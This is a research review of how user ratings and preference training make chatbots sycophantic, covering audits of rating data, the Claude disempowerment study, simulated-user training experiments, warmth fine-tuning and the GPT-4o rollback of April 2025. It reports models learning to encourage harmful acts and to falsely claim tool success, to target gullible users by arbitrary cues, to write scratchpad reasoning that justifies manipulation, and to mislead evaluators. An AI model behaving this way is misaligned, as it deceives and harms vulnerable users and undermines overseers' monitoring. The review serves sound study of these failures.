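A reward model that sometimes scores sycophantic replies higher can still reduce sycophancy overall. When researchers used the Claude 2 reward model to choose among up to 32 drafts from an earlier model, the chosen replies repeated fewer of the user's mistakes and followed fewer wrong suggestions than the earlier model's ordinary replies. But during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, repeated mistakes became more common, and so did feedback biased towards the user's own opinion of a text. The reward model chose less sycophantic drafts when the researchers put a request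 for truthful answers in front of each conversation before scoring, so part of the problem was that the usual scoring did not include such a request.

A newer audit, *From Preference Data to Personalization*, refines the 2023 finding by considering whether the user's claim deserved agreement. Its researchers, mostly at Meta, used a language model to classify each user's claim (as valid, contested or invalid, for example) and to rate each reply on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. The model matched the majority verdict of three of the researchers on 92% of 299 examples. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which the preferred reply was the more validating one, minus the percentage in which it was the less validating one.

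| Dataset | Who chose | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers in the role of user | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Real users of an open website | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Ties were the most common result in all three datasets. Excluding ties, the more validating reply won about 59% of comparisons in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena and 52% in Community Alignment. Much of that preference was for replies that agreed with people who were right, which good raters should reward.

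Chatbot Arena's 23-point lean towards endorsing invalid moral and interpersonal claims is more worrying, because it is the only one of the three datasets in which ordinary users voted on their own conversations. Its votes are therefore the closest to thumbs ratings in an app. The lean fits Shapira and colleagues' conjecture that people favour agreement more when they wrote the prompt themselves. The support is weak, though, because the datasets also differ in their prompts, models and instructions, and the audit's minimum for reporting a category was only a little over 100 comparisons.

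Higher stakes also had different effects. From low-stakes to high-stakes claims, the overall lean towards validation rose from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Chatbot Arena but fell from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF. A fixed human taste for flattery would not produce such different results, so who the raters are and what they are asked must matter a good deal.

### Disempowerment potential in conversations with Claude

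None of these datasets contains thumbs ratings from a commercial chatbot. The most direct evidence on those ratings comes from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), led by Mrinank Sharma, who also co-led the 2023 work. The study uses two separate datasets from Anthropic's Claude. The researchers used the main sample, 1.5 million consumer conversations from one week in December 2025, to estimate how common certain problems are. The feedback dataset contains more than 500,000 interactions that users rated between late 2024 and late 2025.

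The study calls a person situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions do not fit their values. A transcript rarely reveals what someone truly values, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for three kinds of distortion:

- Reality distortion potential means that a conversation could leave the user with false beliefs. In a severe case, the chatbot confirms a delusion about a government plot.
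- Value judgment distortion potential means that the user hands moral judgments to the chatbot. In a severe case, the user trusts no other ethical guidance.
- Action distortion potential means that the user hands over decisions or actions that involve personal values. In a severe case, the chatbot decides many things across the user's life.

Only reality distortion overlaps closely with sycophancy. A chatbot that writes every message in someone's courtship may never have agreed with anything he believes.

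Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, first discarded conversations that seemed irrelevant, such as purely technical ones, leaving about 110,000. The larger Claude Opus 4.5 then graded each kind of potential as none, mild, moderate or severe. On 50 conversations that people had also graded, Opus gave the same grade 74% of the time and came within one grade 96% of the time. An error of one grade is substantial on a four-grade scale, and the researchers warn against treating their rates as precise.

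In the main sample, severe reality distortion potential appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The severe rates for value judgments and actions were lower, but each exceeded one in 10,000. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and about 5% of those about health and wellness. The rate was under 1% in software development, which made up about 40% of use. About one conversation in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, and the potential for distortion was more common when users were more vulnerable.

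The researchers calculate that 100 million conversations a day would include about 76,000 cases of severe reality distortion. This estimate applies Claude's rate to other chatbots, although the researchers expect rates to differ substantially between providers.

Among conversations with moderate or severe reality distortion potential, sycophantic validation was the most common mechanism, and outright invention was rare. In some conversations, the chatbot answered a user's suspicions of surveillance with words like "CONFIRMED". The user then treated each confirmation as proof and added to the story. This resembles the loop Chandra and colleagues simulated, but a transcript cannot show whether the belief would have grown without the chatbot.

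The researchers also looked for signs that a distortion had taken effect, which they call actualised disempowerment. Some users acted on a conspiracy theory that the chatbot had endorsed, for example by ending a relationship. Others sent a message the chatbot had drafted and regretted it, writing things like "it wasn't me". Actualised distortion of reality appeared in 0.048% of the main sample and actualised distortion of actions in 0.018%, while no cases were found of actualised distortion of value judgments. The researchers consider these figures a likely lower bound, because people seldom return to the same conversation to report a regret.

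Moderate or severe potential became more common in the feedback dataset over the year, with a sharp rise around June 2025, though it stayed below 10% of rated interactions. Personal topics made up a growing share of the dataset, but this doesn't fully explain the increase, because the rates also rose within those topics. The timing roughly matches the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but the increase unfolded over several months, which is evidence against a simple effect of the new models. Users may also have grown more willing to disclose distress, or the group of people who leave ratings may have changed. For example, if better models make fewer plain mistakes, fewer people will leave ratings to complain about them, and troubling personal conversations will make up a larger share of the remaining ratings. The researchers could not separate these causes.

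### Approval of the flagged conversations

*Who's in Charge?* tested whether users disliked such conversations by comparing their share of thumbs-up among all thumbs ratings with the overall baseline. In the feedback dataset, the share was above the baseline for conversations with moderate or severe potential for each of the three kinds of distortion. The researchers report that the pattern was consistent across topics.

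When there were signs that a user had come to hold a false belief, the conversation still scored above the baseline, but conversations with signs of realised distortion in actions or value judgments scored well below it. The definitions explain part of that difference, because the classifier often recognised distorted actions and judgments by the user's expressed regret, and people who regret a conversation are unlikely to praise it. The result for value judgments is also uncertain, since the researchers had found no real example on which to check that classifier. Even so, the split makes sense, because a user who now believes in the conspiracy, like Bob, has no reason to complain.

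The comparison does not show what users were approving of, because the researchers had no ratings of alternative replies to the same messages. Users may have liked the chatbot's patience, its detailed answers or the relief of talking to someone at all. Randomised experiments do compare alternative replies, and in several of them people rated agreeable chatbots more highly.

The researchers also tested whether a reward model shared the users' apparent preference. They wrote 3,600 artificial conversations and kept the 360 most likely to draw out a disempowering reply. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 replies to each, and Opus marked which ones supported disempowerment, for example by giving a direct verdict on a moral question the user had asked the chatbot to decide. They then had a standard Anthropic reward model, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, choose the best reply from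 increasingly large sets.

The choice made little difference to the rate of disempowering replies. This reward model therefore did not favour such replies as strongly as the thumbs ratings might suggest, but it also did little to reduce them. The test could have missed a modest effect, because its prompts were deliberately provocative and its grader sometimes marked near-identical replies differently.

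### Who clicks, and in what state

The share of ratings that are thumbs-up depends on who clicks as well as on what people like. Suppose users are pleased with 80% of replies in both coding and personal conversations. If 1% of pleased users and 4% of displeased users click in 10,000 coding conversations, they give 80 thumbs-up and 80 thumbs-down, a share of 50%. If 1% of each group click in 10,000 personal conversations, they give 80 thumbs-up and 20 thumbs-down, a share of 80%. Flagged conversations could therefore score above a baseline without pleasing a larger share of users. The consistency across topics in the Claude data makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out, because clicking habits can also differ within a topic.

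Written feedback is selective too. The praise that Liu and colleagues saw following improper requests came largely from the site behind Chatbot Arena, where many people were testing the models' limits. On WildChat, a free service used for everyday tasks, the prompts that led to praise were of higher quality than average. Depending on the site, then, praise can mean that the answer was good or that the user got round the safety rules.

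Software is also poor at recognising such feedback. In fully labelled conversations, GPT-4o-mini found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none. Liu and colleagues trained two small models, Vicuna and Mistral, to favour praised replies and avoid criticised ones. Vicuna scored slightly worse on a benchmark of difficult user requests, while Mistral improved on a benchmark of simpler questions.

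Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that stress or distress during annotation could also change what paid raters reward. They point out that a reward model learns the average of raters' preferences across all the states they were in when they produced the data. Suppose raters prefer the more validating reply 50% of the time when rested and 70% when strained, and that they are strained for half of their work. The reward model then learns a preference of 60%. More labels gathered under the same conditions would make that estimate more precise but wouldn't correct it, because the errors are all in the same direction. If many raters work under the same strain, checking whether they agree won't reveal the problem either.

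The paper offers a hypothesis, five testable predictions and a plan for a pilot study, but no data. It acknowledges that most public evidence of strain among annotators comes from content moderation, and much less from ranking replies. Its argument concerns paid raters, so extending it to chatbot users is speculative. It seems plausible, though, that the bias would be stronger among users, because people often seek emotional support when they are upset.

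### The case for listening to users

Liu and colleagues concluded that most negative feedback followed unsatisfactory answers. They checked whether users were merely annoyed at being refused, but found that refusals made up less than 3% of replies and were no more common before negative feedback than elsewhere.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that earlier evaluations undervalued such complaints. They had a larger and a smaller model revise 1,000 replies that had drawn complaints in real conversations, once with the complaint and once without it. With the complaint, the larger model resolved the problem in 89% of cases, compared with 70% without it, and the smaller model in 53%, compared with 26%. A separate model then judged which revision was better. When only the revision based on the complaint had resolved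 the problem, the judge picked it 34% of the time for the larger model and 54% for the smaller one. Liu and colleagues had relied on automatic judges of this kind, so poor judging may partly explain their mixed results.

The figures for real conversations are less reliable than they look because a language model decided whether each revision had resolved the complaint, and its decisions agreed only weakly with a human's (a kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The figures could also count sycophancy as success when a revision gives in to a user who wrongly disputes a correct answer.

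Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested simulated feedback on 2,000 answers into which they had inserted known errors. The feedback raised the larger model's success rate from 86% to 96% and the smaller one's from 43% to 78%. Accurate complaints therefore help, but the test did not measure how many real complaints are accurate. Only 48% of the real complaints passed the researchers' own filter for complaints that apply to everyone who might ask the same question. Many of the others expressed a personal wish, such as wanting a vegan version of a recipe.

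Both studies concern written complaints, which often give a reason, unlike a thumbs-down. Still, a developer who ignored all such signals would lose information about errors that automatic judges miss.

Users can also have good reason to approve of a flagged conversation. *Who's in Charge?* distinguishes disempowerment from deference, since people sensibly defer to doctors and some adults choose relationships in which another person takes the lead. The paper allows that the high ratings could reflect a lasting human wish to defer. Someone exhausted by a divorce might ask a chatbot to draft every message to the other side, fully endorse that choice a year later, and still be counted in the study as a case of action distortion potential. Thumbs ratings do not show whether a user will later endorse such a choice or regret it.

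### Approval and the effect of training

An audit can show that people tend to approve of agreeable or disempowering conversations, but not that training on this approval changed a model, because the model may have behaved the same way before the training.

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models whose developers had published versions from each stage of training. On the questions from Perez and colleagues, the models sided with the user 71–72% of the time after pre-training alone. The rate rose to 80–92% after fine-tuning on example replies, before any training on preferences, and to 92–94% in the final versions. The paper also tested the models for giving way to pushback and for social sycophancy, which made nine combinations of model and test. Preference training increased sycophancy in four of the nine, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

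This is strong evidence against treating ratings as the main source of sycophancy in these models. However, the models are small, at 3 to 8 billion parameters, and the result depends on the preference data their developers chose, so a company that gives thumbs ratings more weight could see a different one. Ratings can also do harm by failing to remove sycophancy that they didn't cause. Sharma and colleagues found that Claude 2 was already sycophantic when its reinforcement learning began, and argued that a reward model that strongly penalised sycophancy should have trained it out. To measure what a given kind of feedback adds, researchers would need to train copies of one model on different feedback and compare how they behave.

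## Training experiments: what models learn from feedback that can be gamed

In November 2024, Williams and colleagues took a chatbot that behaved well, let simulated users rate its replies, retrained it on the ratings and repeated the cycle. They were looking for feedback gaming, in which a model earns better ratings by influencing or deceiving the rater instead of by being more helpful. They call a user gameable if harmful behaviour can win that user's approval.

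### From simulated thumbs to new behaviour

Their main model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta that had already been through safety training. Each round of the experiment had four steps:

1. The model talks to simulated users. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written 128,000 starting prompts for these conversations, covering 28 sub-environments such as gambling, anger and flight booking.
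2. A second language model takes the user's point of view and rates each reply from 1 to 10. The score is an average over the ratings it considers possible, so a 60% chance of an 8 and a 40% chance of a 6 gives 7.2.
3. The best-rated sixteenth of the conversations count as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down.
4. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization trains the model on these labels, and the updated model starts the next round.

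The researchers continued training until the average rating stopped rising. They then examined the highest-rated version because they assumed a company would choose it.

| Setting | Starting prompts | Why a bad reply could earn a good rating | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | 76,800 | The user badly wants permission for something harmful | To encourage the user |
| Booking assistance | 12,800 | The booking tool fails, and the user cannot see that | To claim success, change the subject or talk the user out of the trip |
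| Action advice | 25,600 | Users who try the risky thing enjoy it at first and rate later replies higher | To leave out the drawbacks |
| Political questions | 12,800 | The user's question reveals an opinion | To agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a lottery habit wondered about selling medicine from her workplace to pay for tickets. The trained model praised the plan and told her it was only borrowing. Before training, the model almost never replied this way, except sometimes in the advice setting. It was already sycophantic on political questions, and training made it more so.

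Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, faster than the researchers expected. The procedure contained no instruction to encourage anyone, and the best-rated replies often conflicted with the model's safety training, so the model could find them only by chance while sampling.

The exact solution to the RLHF objective suggests why repeated training rounds are so effective. If a reply scores one point above the alternatives, each round at β = 1 multiplies its odds by 2.7. Ten rounds multiply them by about 22,000, which would raise the reply's probability from one in 10,000 to 69%. These numbers are illustrative. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization has a somewhat different objective, but it also builds each round on the previous one.

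The result also held for other models and another training method. Google's Gemma 2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became much more harmful. A simpler method, which only trained Llama to imitate the best-rated conversations, had similar effects, although more slowly and less reliably.

### Why a gameable 2% is enough

In the first runs, every simulated user was gameable. Williams and colleagues thought this was unrealistic for therapy conversations, because many people who seek help would rather hear a hard truth than get permission to keep drinking. They therefore added users who were not gameable. The profiles given to the model described gameable users as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group while treating the other 98% properly.

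Some invented ratings show why. Suppose gameable users give encouragement an 8 and honest advice a 4, while other users give encouragement a 3 and honest advice a 7. The average rating then depends on how the model behaves:

- honest with everyone: 0.98 × 7 + 0.02 × 4 = 6.94;
- encouraging with everyone: 0.98 × 3 + 0.02 × 8 = 3.10;
- encouraging only with gameable users: 0.98 × 7 + 0.02 × 8 = 7.02.

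Flattering everyone would sharply lower ratings, but the honest majority does not protect the users whose feedback can be gamed, because the model that tells the two groups apart earns the highest average. Its lead over the honest model is only 0.08 points, but even a small lead can matter because training adjusts the probability of each reply given the conversation before it. In the exact solution, the best reply to a prompt depends only on the rewards for that prompt, not on how many users send other prompts. Real training is less exact, because a rare group supplies few examples and what the model learns from one group can affect its replies to another. In the experiment, though, the effect showed little sign of fading as the share of gameable users shrank.

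The model needs a cue to tell the groups apart. In the main experiment, the cue was a profile that resembled a chatbot's stored memory of the user. Because the word "gullible" is close to a label for the right target, the researchers also tried other cues, this time with equal numbers of gameable and other users:

- Without the profile, but with messages that made the user's type fairly clear, the model learned the harmful behaviour faster than before.
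- When the type was hard to tell from the message, the model struggled if it had one exchange to go on but managed easily with two.
- When both groups opened with identical messages, only the conversation could separate them. The model behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with others.
- When the groups differed only in their favourite colour, the model learned to encourage users who liked red and to advise those who liked blue properly.

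The colour result shows that a model can target vulnerable people without any notion of vulnerability. It can use any detail that correlates with their ratings. Williams and colleagues suspect that calling a user gullible even slowed the learning by making the safety-trained model more careful.

The even split made gameable users easier to identify in these tests than in the 2% case. With the invented ratings above, encouragement earns a higher expected rating once the user is more likely than not to be gameable. In an even mix, any cue that is somewhat more common among gameable users is enough to reach that point. If only 2% are gameable, the cue has to be more than 49 times as common among them as among everyone else. An explicit profile can be that informative, but a hesitant tone in one message probably cannot. The 2% result is therefore most relevant to products that remember a lot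 about their users.

### Why ordinary tests missed it

Williams and colleagues tested their trained models on two sycophancy tests from Sharma and colleagues (2023) and a common test for toxic language. Even the models trained entirely on gameable users often scored about the same as the original model. The therapy model trained with 2% gameable users showed no difference from the original.

Such tests average results over general questions. They rarely include a dependent person pleading for permission to gamble, so they do not trigger the behaviour. Williams and colleagues compare it to a backdoor, a hidden response that a model gives only to a particular trigger. Attackers usually plant backdoors, but this one arose from ordinary optimisation.

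A developer could check for the problem by inspecting replies to prompts like those used in training. A judge model detected most of the overt harm in therapy talk and politics but was less reliable on the subtler behaviour in booking and advice. Such checks are harder for outside evaluators, who usually do not have the training prompts.

### Remedies that only partly worked

The researchers first tried mixing safety data into every round. They used two public datasets, Anthropic's HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, counting preferred replies as thumbs-up and rejected ones as thumbs-down. This only slightly reduced harmful behaviour in therapy conversations, even when safety data made up 75% of the training examples. The models did score better on standard safety tests, so a developer relying on those tests would have thought the fix had worked. HH-RLHF may also have been poorly suited to the task,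 because its raters also tended to prefer validating replies.

They then had GPT-4o-mini judge the conversations and veto harmful ones before training. They tried a general instruction, a written set of principles and a five-point harm scale, and in another version they used the vetoed replies as negative examples. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly best.

In therapy talk and politics, the judge removed much of the openly harmful material, but the trained model still produced openly harmful replies because it had learned from the borderline ones that the judge let through. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the false claims of success, but the model increasingly steered users away from making the booking at all, which was harder for the judge to recognise and would be harder for a user too. Filtering still leaves harmful replies that users reward and the judge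 can't recognise, and further training pushes the model towards them.

### Reasoning that justifies the reward

Williams and colleagues took a therapy model trained with users, 10% of whom were gameable, and gave it a private scratchpad where it could write out its reasoning before answering. It had not had a scratchpad during training. They showed it the same person twice, once with gameable traits and once without, and compared its notes.

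Reasoning almost never led the model to drop a harmful reply. Its notes usually contained arguments that encouragement would be good for the user, even in a case the researchers had written to make this as hard as possible to argue. The notes quite often included proposals to manipulate or deceive users for their own supposed benefit, and a few contained an explicit harmful aim. The researchers call this "RL-induced motivated reasoning", after the human habit of finding arguments for what one already wants to do.

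The notes do not prove that the model had a plan. Earlier research had found that written reasoning can differ from the process that produces an answer, and Williams and colleagues draw no firm conclusion about intent. Whether or not the model had a plan, the result is discouraging for monitoring, because someone reading the scratchpad to check on the chatbot would mostly find concern for the user's welfare.

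### Did the experiment assume its result?

The researchers wrote the simulated users' instructions in a way that rewarded harmful replies. The booking tool failed every time. In the advice setting, simulated users who took up smoking or gambling had a good experience and then gave higher ratings. A sceptic can fairly say that a model trained under these conditions will learn to do harm, and that this reveals little about real users.

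Williams and colleagues concede that parts of the set-up are unrealistic, but say they wanted to show what can emerge in plausible conditions and did not try to estimate how often it happens. They say their case requires only a small minority of people to be gameable, and they consider it plausible that some people reward validation, overlook later consequences or cannot see that a chatbot has deceived them. Running the loop on real users would be costly, and repeatedly exposing people in distress to such a model would be hard to justify ethically.

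The reply makes a convincing case that gaming can happen, but other features of the experiment also favoured it. User ratings were the only reward, unless the researchers mixed in safety data, whereas companies combine such ratings with other signals. Ratings were also plentiful, with one conversation in eight receiving a label, while real users rarely give them. Sparser ratings would probably slow the learning, although a company with millions of users could still collect many.

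The effect of model size is harder to assess. The 2% result comes from a model with 8 billion parameters, tiny by 2026 standards. A larger model should be better at picking up cues about a user, but it may also have had more thorough safety training. Williams and colleagues expect better optimisation methods to make manipulation more effective. Their training on conversations of up to ten steps was too unstable to test this, and did not produce significantly more harm than training on one or two steps. The experiment therefore does not test Carroll and colleagues' theoretical worry about influence that brings rewards slowly.

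Later work has extended parts of the argument. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) reports that a small volume of malicious feedback from ordinary users can make a model repeat false information. This supports the idea that a few raters can have a large effect, but those raters intend the damage, unlike a lonely person who clicks thumbs-up. Han and colleagues used reactions from real users, and their most strongly optimised chatbot began to overuse affectionate goodbyes, a mild form of gaming that did not target vulnerable people.

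### Convincing real evaluators

Williams and colleagues pointed to a study from about the same time for evidence from real people. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked whether training for approval makes a model more correct or only more persuasive. They chose tasks with known answers so they could measure correctness and persuasiveness separately.

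In the first task, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. The researchers trained it with one of two reward models, one based on people's judgments of answers and arguments for this task and the other on Chatbot Arena users' votes. In the second task, a model wrote computer programs and earned a reward if a program passed the two simplest available tests. This imitated human checking, because people in a pilot study typically wrote two or three simple tests. The model in each task had 7 billion parameters.

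The researchers recruited 35 people for the reading task and 10 students for the programming task. Participants had three minutes to judge an answer or ten minutes to judge a program. They earned more for correct verdicts and did not know which version of the model they were judging. The last column of the table covers questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Training reward | Change in approval | Verdicts that were wrong | Wrong outputs accepted as correct |
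|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific judgments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness hardly improved in any of the three. The trained reading model invented more believable evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The trained programming model wrote tangled code that passed the evaluators' own tests but failed more thorough ones. Most evaluators were worse at judging the trained models' output, even though they spent at least as much time on it. When the researchers rewarded correctness instead, the models improved at the tasks and misled people far less.

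These results would strongly support the claim that training amplifies whatever convinces people, but they are now in doubt. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reported major bugs in the code, which they believe made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. They corrected one of the experiments, ran it again and found no evidence for the original claims. Carroll had co-led the simulated-user study that cited Wen and colleagues for support, so the criticism weakens a defence of his own earlier work.

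A commenter in the forum discussion *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF* says that Wen has defended the set-up as realistic, but the commenter was not persuaded. The critics reran only one of the three experiments, so their work neither confirms nor overturns the other two. People did accept more wrong answers from the models that Wen and colleagues trained, but it is no longer safe to assume that ordinary RLHF produces such models.

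Chandna and colleagues question whether this study demonstrated that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, but they do not dispute the claim itself.

### Training for warmth

Rewarding a warm tone could also make a chatbot more sycophantic. Users give warm replies heart reactions, and training on those reactions makes a chatbot warmer. By the covariance theorem, rewarding warmth also increases agreement if the model's warmer replies tend to agree with users more, even if raters do not care about agreement.

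Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested whether training for a warm tone affects accuracy. They took 3,667 replies from real chatbot conversations and told GPT-4o to rewrite each one in a warmer style without changing its meaning or facts. They then fine-tuned five models, from an 8-billion-parameter Llama to GPT-4o itself, on the rewritten replies, without using any ratings.

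The tests covered trivia, common misconceptions, medical knowledge and conspiracy theories. Depending on the model and test, the original models had answered between 4% and 35% of questions wrongly. After warmth training, errors rose by 7.4 percentage points on average on plain questions, with increases of 8.6 points on medical questions and 4.9 on trivia. The researchers then added personal remarks or mistaken beliefs to the questions:

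- If the user expressed sadness, the gap between warm and original models grew to 11.9 points.
- If the user expressed admiration for or deference to the model, the gap shrank to 5.2 points.
- If the user stated a false belief, the warm models made 11 points more errors than the originals.
- If the user stated a false belief and also expressed an emotion, the gap was 12.1 points.

Overall, the warm models were about 40% more likely to affirm a false belief. The abstract says errors increased by 10 to 30 percentage points, well above the average for plain questions. Oxford Internet Institute's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (2026) reports this as "between 10 and 30 per cent more mistakes", which is a different quantity. For example, a rise in the error rate from 10% to 20% is 10 percentage points, but 100% more mistakes.

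Any fine-tuning can damage a model, so to isolate the effect of warmth, the researchers also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style (direct, concise and emotionally neutral). The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the original models' to 13 points below. They were lower than the warm models' in every condition, and significantly so in 79% of conditions. The 2025 preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, included this control for only two models, and the published version added GPT-4o.

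The cold-trained control models make it unlikely that fine-tuning in general explains the increase in errors. This control is weaker for GPT-4o than for the two open models, because GPT-4o's cold version needed a lower learning rate than its warm one when training proved unstable. Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that cold and warm replies may also differ in more than warmth. The warm models gave shorter answers, but adjusting for length reduced the average effect only from 7.4 to 7.0 points. Four of the five warm models kept their scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, and the smallest scored lower on one of them. Instructing a model to be warm also tended to increase errors, though less consistently than training did.

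The experiment is good evidence that warmth training can produce sycophancy without any reward for agreement. It doesn't show how much warmer training on real ratings would make a model, or whether a company that trained for both warmth and accuracy would see the same trade-off. Nearly all the questions had checkable answers, but the researchers also found early signs of excessive affirmation in personal advice.

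The trade-off may come partly from the training examples. People often show warmth in writing by avoiding contradiction, and a model that learns the tone may learn to do the same. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training on replies that disagree kindly, as a skilled therapist might. Cheung and Yang (2026) tried a similar approach in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*. They rewrote the user's messages to sound disagreeable and paired them with warm replies that calmed the conversation, and they report an improvement in tests on four models.

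Cheung and Yang focused on a model's resistance to users who try to trick it into harmful answers. They found that ordinary warmth training weakened this resistance, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues' warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals. The results may differ because of the models, the attacks or the training data. Cheung and Yang's method would need a separate test on users who are both mistaken and unhappy, the group with whom Ibrahim and colleagues' warm models did worst.

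## The GPT-4o update of April 2025 and what changed afterwards

In April 2025, OpenAI added a reward based on thumbs ratings to the training of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. It withdrew the new version within days because the chatbot had become too eager to please. This is the best-documented case of user ratings apparently making a real product more sycophantic. It is weaker evidence than a training experiment because OpenAI changed several things at once, and most of what outsiders know comes from the company or from employees who spoke to reporters.

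### From rollout to rollback

OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the model's first year. For each, engineers tested many small training changes separately and then merged the promising ones into a single model. The April version included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. OpenAI expected users to notice little difference.

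- On Thursday 24 April, the company began the rollout, and it finished the next day.
- Over the weekend, staff monitored early usage and user feedback, and by Sunday they could see that the model was misbehaving.
- Late on Sunday night, they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before every conversation. This was a quick way to reduce the flattery without retraining.
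- On Monday 28 April, they began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.
- OpenAI published a short explanation on 29 April and a longer one on 2 May.

The flattery attracted most of the ridicule. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that when a user jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", the chatbot replied that the idea had potential. More worryingly, OpenAI admitted that the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. Neither of OpenAI's posts quantifies how much more often the new version did these things than the old one.

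### Known changes and suspected causes

OpenAI knew what it had changed in the update but was much less sure which change made the model sycophantic. The table groups the main claims by how firmly their sources state them.

| Claim | Source | How firmly |
|---|---|---|
| The update made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic | OpenAI | As fact, without figures |
| It added a reward based on thumbs ratings | OpenAI | As fact |
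| The combined changes weakened the primary reward, which had held sycophancy in check | OpenAI | As a belief |
| User feedback amplified the shift | OpenAI | As likely |
| Memory makes sycophancy worse | OpenAI | In some cases, with no evidence of a broad increase |
| Training gave too much weight to exchanges that users liked | Hill and Valentino-DeVries | As the cause that staff found |

The suspected mechanism is the one in the earlier worked example with two rewards, but OpenAI has not published the weights.

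OpenAI's explanation became more cautious within three days. On 29 April, it blamed an excessive focus on short-term feedback. On 2 May, it listed several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, said that each "may have played a part", and called this an early assessment. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, writing in the *New York Times* that November, were firmer about the cause than OpenAI had been in either post. They interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, so they may have learned of later internal work. But neither they nor OpenAI have published a test that isolates the effect of the reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

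In its first post about the update, OpenAI described thumbs ratings as one of the signals it already used to train its models. The April update therefore changed how the ratings entered training, or how much they counted, and a before-and-after comparison is between two models that were both trained with user feedback.

OpenAI replaced the update with an earlier version that it described as more balanced. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, this was a March release known internally as GG, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had included it in his complaint that the last couple of updates were too sycophantic. The company kept GG because going back further would have meant losing its gains in mathematics, science and coding. If GG was already sycophantic, the reward added in April can explain only the additional sycophancy.

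Besides ratings, the fresher data in the April update may have contributed to its sycophancy. Yang and colleagues measured how strongly each training dataset from three open models activated an internal pattern associated with sycophancy. In every model, the four highest-scoring datasets came from fine-tuning on example replies, so a change of data can plausibly affect sycophancy.

One of their models, OLMo 3, also became more sycophantic after its preference training ended. It sided with the user's opinion on 82% of questions after that stage and on 94% after a further stage that rewarded answers a program could verify. Yang and colleagues did not study GPT-4o, a much larger model with undisclosed training data, but their results show that sycophancy can increase during training for reasons other than a reward for approval.

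### How the update passed review

OpenAI checked the new version in four ways before release, and each check missed the problem for a different reason.

The offline evaluations, which test a model on fixed sets of prompts, covered mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality. The results generally looked good, but none of them measured sycophancy. OpenAI had listed sycophancy as a behaviour to avoid and had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance, but it hadn't made that work part of the release process. Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022.

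OpenAI's safety evaluations could block a release, but they mostly focused on malicious users seeking dangerous help. They also covered high-stakes questions on subjects such as suicide and health. A model that encourages a well-meaning person to act rashly is a different problem, and OpenAI admitted that its safety work had not given personal advice much attention.

The small group of users who tried the new version in the A/B test seemed to like it. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the version, known as HH, stood out from a handful of candidates because users preferred its replies and were more likely to return to it daily. The company relied on these two measures, and a sycophantic model could do well on both.

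The hands-on testers came closest to catching the problem. OpenAI says that some of them felt the model was slightly off and others were more worried about its changed tone, but that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. However, three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, had set up a Slack channel specifically to discuss HH's sycophancy. In both accounts, the testers had doubts and the company released the model because users in the trial had liked it. The accounts differ on how clearly the testers had identified the problem, which matters for judging whether OpenAI lacked a warning or ignored one.

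Users approved of the model in the trial and then complained within a weekend, but the average user may never have disliked it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries attribute the complaints to OpenAI's most vocal users, and with 500 million people using the product each week, many could post angrily even if average ratings rose. Flattery may also be easier to recognise in other people's conversations. Someone whose business plan gets a glowing review may believe it until he sees the model praise an obviously bad plan, such as the one for the cereal cafe.

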